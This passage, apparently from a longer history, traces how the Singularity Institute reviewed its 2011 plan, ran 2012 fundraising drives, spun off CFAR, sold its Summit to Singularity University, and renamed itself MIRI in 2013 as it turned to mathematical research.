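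A would-be volunteer whose repeated messages to the institute had gone unanswered offered to fix punctuation. Muehlhauser gave out his own email address, but explained that most volunteers did not turn out to be useful and that he had six to eight who were.

In the second post, *Funding Good Research* (2012), Muehlhauser answered Sotala with another option, commissioning papers from academics, and cited the $20,000 grant to Rachael Briggs as an example. Readers disagreed about the price. A consultant estimated that $20,000 would buy about 12 days of work at the consultant's own rate. Another reader noted that an American education research association gave grants of up to $20,000 for year-long projects and asked only that grantees write an article good enough to submit to a journal. The institute, by contrast, wanted publication in one of a short list of journals, which no author could guarantee.

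A third reader thought $20,000 was a lot for a journal article but worth it for one by Briggs, because philosophers would give it far more attention than dozens of papers by other people. Someone else suggested spending half the money on a grant and half on a prize open to anyone, then comparing the results. Readers could raise these questions about value for money because Muehlhauser had given a price. One reader of the third post, on short introductions to AI risk, was "much more tempted to donate" because of the proposals.

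### The July review and the summer drive

On 16 July Muehlhauser compared the institute's position with its August 2011 strategic plan, which had 20 goals but no deadlines. He remembered hoping to complete most of the goals by the end of 2012 and knowing that the institute could not manage them all.

Muehlhauser counted a little over half of the goals as done. The institute had held the 2011 Summit with corporate sponsors, recruited research associates and remote researchers, improved its contact with donors and secured lines of credit. He counted the website as done too, although the institute had dropped plans for videos and for articles on other sites as not worth the cost. About five goals were partly done, including orientation for new staff and a set of nine financial standards for charities, of which the institute had met six. It had decided against one of the other three, a board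 with five independent members, because Muehlhauser had heard too many "nightmare stories" about large boards.

The institute made the least progress on its research goals. Of the four in the plan, it had clearly completed only recruitment. It had partly described its open problems and had done little to estimate the level of AI risk. Muehlhauser would have liked to hire another researcher for the risk estimates. He had never expected the institute to be solving problems in Friendly AI theory by the end of 2012. The institute had also made little progress on applying for grants or reaching the wider public.

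He nevertheless marked all four of the plan's top priorities with "Check", including public-facing research. MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reprinted that verdict and introduced it by saying that, without "a previously defined metric for success", progress updates left people unable to judge an organisation's achievements. Karnofsky had made a similar criticism in May. The review was a better answer to it than the monthly reports had been, because readers could compare the results with goals published a year earlier. However, Muehlhauser was still assessing his own organisation.

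Muehlhauser wrote that the institute was "a bit behind" where he had hoped, largely because launching CFAR had taken so much effort. One donor had failed to pay a $46,000 pledge despite repeated reminders, a loss equal to almost a third of the winter drive. He wrote that the institute had been "in pretty bad shape" when he and Helm arrived as interns in April 2011, and that several of the problems they had found still needed fixing. The reforms took time and sometimes money, but he said they were "generally unexciting to donors". He did not think the institute could finish them unless fundraising improved within three to six months.

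In May he had told Yudkowsky that many of the same repairs cost very little. Both statements can be true, since a database or a strategic plan needs little cash but takes staff time that donors would rather see spent on research.

Readers mostly praised the review. One wrote that Muehlhauser was really turning things around, and another was glad to see "serious applied rationality at the executive levels". One was very pleased that a professional author would take over Yudkowsky's books, but another found the lack of progress on them the only really disappointing part of the review. Another reader wanted an analysis of what could go wrong for the institute itself over the next year.

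The review ended with an appeal for the summer fundraiser, in which large donors had promised to match up to $150,000. One reader had not known about it and wondered how many others had missed it. Another asked why nobody had announced it on LessWrong. Muehlhauser announced it there on 20 July in *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012). Donors had given $70,000 by then. A commenter on that post thanked him and admitted to not having kept up with the institute's site.

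The drive reached $150,000 on the evening of 29 July, or $300,000 with the matching money. More than half of the $150,000 had arrived in the nine days after the forum post. The post probably helped, but donations had also surged at the end of the winter drive. The institute may not have kept all the money, because donors could direct their gifts, and the matching money, to CFAR.

The institute raised $50,000 more than it had the previous summer, despite Karnofsky's advice to withhold donations. One donor gave twice as much as in earlier drives because the institute seemed to be "maturing as an organization". The donor also liked the attitude of its replies to Karnofsky.

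## How the institute narrowed itself into MIRI

Donors to the summer 2012 drive could send their gifts to CFAR because the institute was preparing to give up part of its work. At the start of 2012 it taught reasoning skills, ran a large conference and studied the risks of AI. Thirteen months later it did only the research and had a new name. People who followed the monthly reports knew that the institute would stop teaching, but they had no warning that it would also give up the conference and change its name.

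### Rationality training

The institute had started teaching rationality partly to find people for its main work. Muehlhauser explained this in a comment on JoshuaFox's *The Singularity Wars* (2013), a short history of the organisations with "Singularity" in their names. The institute's writing about future technology had not attracted enough people who could think about the subject "in non-crazy ways", so Yudkowsky turned to building a community around good thinking. The institute went back to AI once enough people had gathered.

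Fox, a research associate at the institute, found its website by chance in 2005 and assumed others would too. He came to accept that the rationality work brought in good people much more effectively, but he thought it distracted from reducing AI risk and was glad to see it go.

In the December 2011 report, Muehlhauser gave a more practical reason for separating the two activities, the "branding confusion" caused by doing both. The August 2011 strategic plan had already reached this conclusion. The staff called the future organisation "Rationality Org", and Salamon and Yudkowsky were writing its core lessons and testing them on different groups. Muehlhauser expected it to open in late 2012 or early 2013 and to bring "significant funding" to work on existential risk.

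By January the name was "Rationality Group". MIRI had made one trial hire for it, contacted dozens of other possible team members and published a draft lesson with slides and booklets. In February the team tested lessons on small groups every week and produced one on the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. These bullets were more useful to donors than most, because anyone could download a lesson and judge it.

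The organisation already existed as a legal entity. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, a chronology written mainly by Issa Rice, dates the organisation's articles of incorporation to July 2011, when it was called the Feynman Foundation. It legally took its present name on 10 July 2012. The chronology also dates its approval as a tax-exempt charity to July 2011, but MIRI told newsletter subscribers a year later that the approval was recent. July 2011 may be the date from which the exemption applied.

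In late March the team advertised three summer camps in Anna Salamon's *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012). Two would last three days and cost $650, and the third would last eight days and cost $1,500. Participants would practise making rough estimates and using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, in daily life. They would also work on body language and fashion sense. Salamon published survey results from the previous summer's camp, where the median rating was 10 out of 10 for being glad to have come and 7.5 for whether participants' lives would go significantly differently. The second rating was a prediction, because participants answered as they were leaving.

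One LessWrong reader, who expected to apply, worried that the advertisement would make outsiders think the camp was a "multilevel marketing seminar" or a Christian retreat, and wanted a breakdown of costs to show that it was not a fundraiser for the institute. Another reader thought it sounded like an ordinary self-help scam, complete with testimonials. When someone asked for negative reviews, the organisers posted the complaints from the survey.

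The figures they gave suggest that the camps lost money. Food and lodging cost about $115 per person per night, and a three-day camp included four nights, which used $460 of each $650 fee. With about two dozen participants, that left less than $5,000 for everything else. Salamon wrote that each workshop occupied about five full-time staff for over a month beforehand, most of them paid $3,000 a month, or roughly $15,000 in total. The camps were evidently not yet bringing in the "significant funding" that Muehlhauser had hoped for in December, though Salamon expected to raise prices in later years.

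The April report from MIRI announced the final name, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The first camp began on 11 May, the day Karnofsky published his critique, and ran until 13 May. MIRI wrote that the camp "surpassed our expectations" and promised details later. By July CFAR had a website and planned randomised controlled trials of how rationality training affects people's lives in the long term.

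The April report also introduced SPARC, a mathematics camp that the institute hoped would help it find young researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *Teaching Today's AI Students to Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (2018) names its founders as Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Salamon and Yan Zhang. It describes the camp's purpose more broadly, as helping mathematically gifted teenagers with a range of problems, including gaps in their education about AI. The founders believed that AI was more likely to be safe if the people working on it were thoughtful and broad-minded. The first camp was held in Berkeley in August 2012, and SPARC later grew into a two-week programme for 30 to 35 students each summer.

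The institute later counted SPARC among the five workshops that CFAR ran in 2012, so one of the institute's recruiting projects had moved to the new organisation. By January 2013, Salamon was CFAR's executive director and CFAR ran entirely on its own funding, roughly on the schedule Muehlhauser had given a year earlier.

### The January discussions and Vassar's departure

Staff held long strategy discussions in January 2012, which gave them a good opportunity to decide what else to give up. According to MIRI, they compared possible futures and asked what the institute should do "right now" and how it could work with other organisations concerned with existential risk. The report does not connect these questions to any particular programme, so readers could not have known whether staff discussed selling the Summit.

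The same report mentions Vassar's departure as president at the end of its bullet on new team members, after listing a new board member, four research associates and an executive assistant. It contains no thanks to him or description of his work for the institute.

Muehlhauser wrote a proper tribute a year later, in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), which he called "long overdue". He credited Vassar with nearly doubling the institute's budget between 2009 and 2011 and with building up the Summit. He thought Vassar's most important contribution might have been turning internet discussions into a movement of people who met in person, first in New York and then in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several of them, including Shulman and Willey, later joined the staff. Vassar remained on the board. The company he had left to help found opened in early 2013 as MetaMed, which researched medical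 treatments for individual patients.

### The sale of the Summit

The Summit was the most prominent long-term project in the monthly reports. In December 2011 Muehlhauser listed ten confirmed speakers, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He contrasted this early start with the previous year, when preparations had effectively begun in May. He also mentioned a possible European Summit, but the reports for January, February, April and May don't mention it. Their only news of the 2012 conference was a new website, in April.

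The Summit took place in San Francisco in October 2012. On 6 December Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the event, along with the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. Singularity University was a Californian organisation that taught business and government leaders about fast-changing technologies. The institute agreed to change its name and to help produce the Summit in some later years.

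The buyer had approached the institute in late 2011, at about the time the monthly reports began, according to MIRI's January 2013 newsletter. The two sides may have been negotiating throughout the series. Organisations usually keep such talks private, and announcing them could have put off speakers and sponsors. But the institute had asked donors in its winter drive to support a bigger Summit and in its summer drive to help stage it, and they did not know it might sell the event.

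The sale made sense to people who knew both organisations. Fox thought the Summit had always suited Singularity University better, since Summit speakers talked about whatever technology interested them. The two groups also used the word "singularity" differently. Yudkowsky meant an intelligence explosion, while Kurzweil, the university's chancellor, meant accelerating technological change in general.

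Kurzweil was listed on the institute's board for several years, but as far as Muehlhauser could tell from the minutes, for most of that time Kurzweil did not know he was a member.

A donor who commented on JoshuaFox's history had found it "bizzare" that the institute gave a stage to people who did not really agree with it, and now expected to give more.

Neither the press release nor the institute's newsletters give the price, though Muehlhauser called it "a sizable chunk of funding". Most of the money went into a separate fund for a future team of Friendly AI researchers, according to MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). The institute could not use that fund for its daily costs and had lost the income from the conference, so it still needed donors.

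### The "pivot to research"

The institute opened its next fundraiser on the day of the sale. It told supporters in MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) that it had spent most of its twelve years on movement-building. It now considered that work "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research" and planned to spend a much larger share of its funds on research in 2013.

This answered the reader who had asked Muehlhauser in January when the institute would switch to doing mainly research. The institute said it was switching because its community had grown large enough to include many qualified researchers, whom it could hire if it had the money. In March, however, Muehlhauser had written that hardly anyone had the ability and motivation a Friendly AI team needed. In the same fundraising appeal, the institute promised to "try hard to recruit enough top-level math talent" for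 such a team, so it had not solved that problem. It had probably found enough people to start with, but not the team it ultimately wanted.

Its best evidence was a workshop in Berkeley that November. Yudkowsky, Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spent a week on one mathematical problem, mostly to find out whether it was tractable and how large a team should be. They estimated that their results were worth one to three papers. Only Yudkowsky was on the staff, but Christiano and Bárász had joined as research associates in January, a change reported in the same bullet as Vassar's departure.

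Eight donors, including Bárász and board member Kevin Fischer, promised to match gifts up to $115,000. The institute extended the original deadline of 5 January to 20 January. Donors had given $93,000 by the time of the January newsletter and reached the full amount by the deadline, for a total of $230,000 with the match.

CFAR was planning its own fundraiser, so supporters of both now had to choose. In the discussion of the institute's drive, Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's best-known writers, asked whether to give to the institute or to CFAR. Yudkowsky thought the institute's long-term prospects depended on CFAR. Although the two organisations now had separate names and budgets, he still expected the research to need the people that rationality training brought in.

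### The new name

The institute took its new name on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained in its announcement that it had agreed to the change as part of the Summit sale, to prevent confusion with Singularity University. Muehlhauser could hardly have mentioned the coming change in his monthly reports without revealing the sale. A year earlier, he had worried about confusion between AI research and rationality training, but had not suggested that the institute's name was a problem.

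The institute chose the new name after market research. Researchers had warned that they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and that the organisation's work could change over time. The institute therefore wanted a general name, like those of the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory. It also liked that "MIRI" was easy to spell and pronounce and reflected the institute's move towards technical research. The announcement described "a singular focus on research", now that CFAR had taken over the rationality work and Singularity University had taken over the Summit.

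Most commenters on the LessWrong post *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* approved of the change. One said that almost everyone who was not deeply familiar with the two organisations confused them, including nearly every journalist. Another had mentioned the Singularity Institute to people in the pub, who replied, "ah, Kurzweil!" A third pointed out that "Miri" was also an episode of *Star Trek* in which a disaster kills most of a planet's population and the surviving children refuse to believe they are in danger. Fox liked the name but thought it might be too broad, because it would suit any AI research group, including one rushing to build the technology.

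Three of the seven staff members from December 2011 had left, and the institute had given up the activities they ran. Salamon had gone to CFAR, and Willey had moved to Michigan after organising the last three Summits. Anissimov left in January because of the sale and changes to the institute's public communications, according to MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013). One commenter nonetheless thought that nothing had really changed and that the institute was "still the same people, doing the same things".

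The November workshop produced MIRI's first mathematical paper, which it released as a draft in March. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Christiano, the lead author, proposed a way around this by giving sentences probabilities, so that a system could describe its own probabilities almost exactly. In Yudkowsky's account, Christiano arrived with the idea and the group spent the week proving that one version after another would not work, until they found one that might. They hoped it would help an AI to trust a successor that reasoned by the same rules. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, commented on the draft within hours.

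In the April newsletter, MIRI told supporters that it had "finally transformed" itself into an institute for the mathematics of trustworthy AI, which it said had been its goal for about a decade. It had celebrated on 11 April with a party for about 50 people in San Francisco, during a second workshop with Yudkowsky and eleven visiting researchers. The institute had changed its priorities, but it still relied heavily on visitors for the mathematics. Several of its articles were also waiting for volunteer proofreaders, and it called the shortage of proofreaders its biggest bottleneck in publishing.

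By 2025 MIRI's main work had shifted from mathematics to persuading governments and the public to halt the development of superintelligent AI through an international agreement. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued for this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
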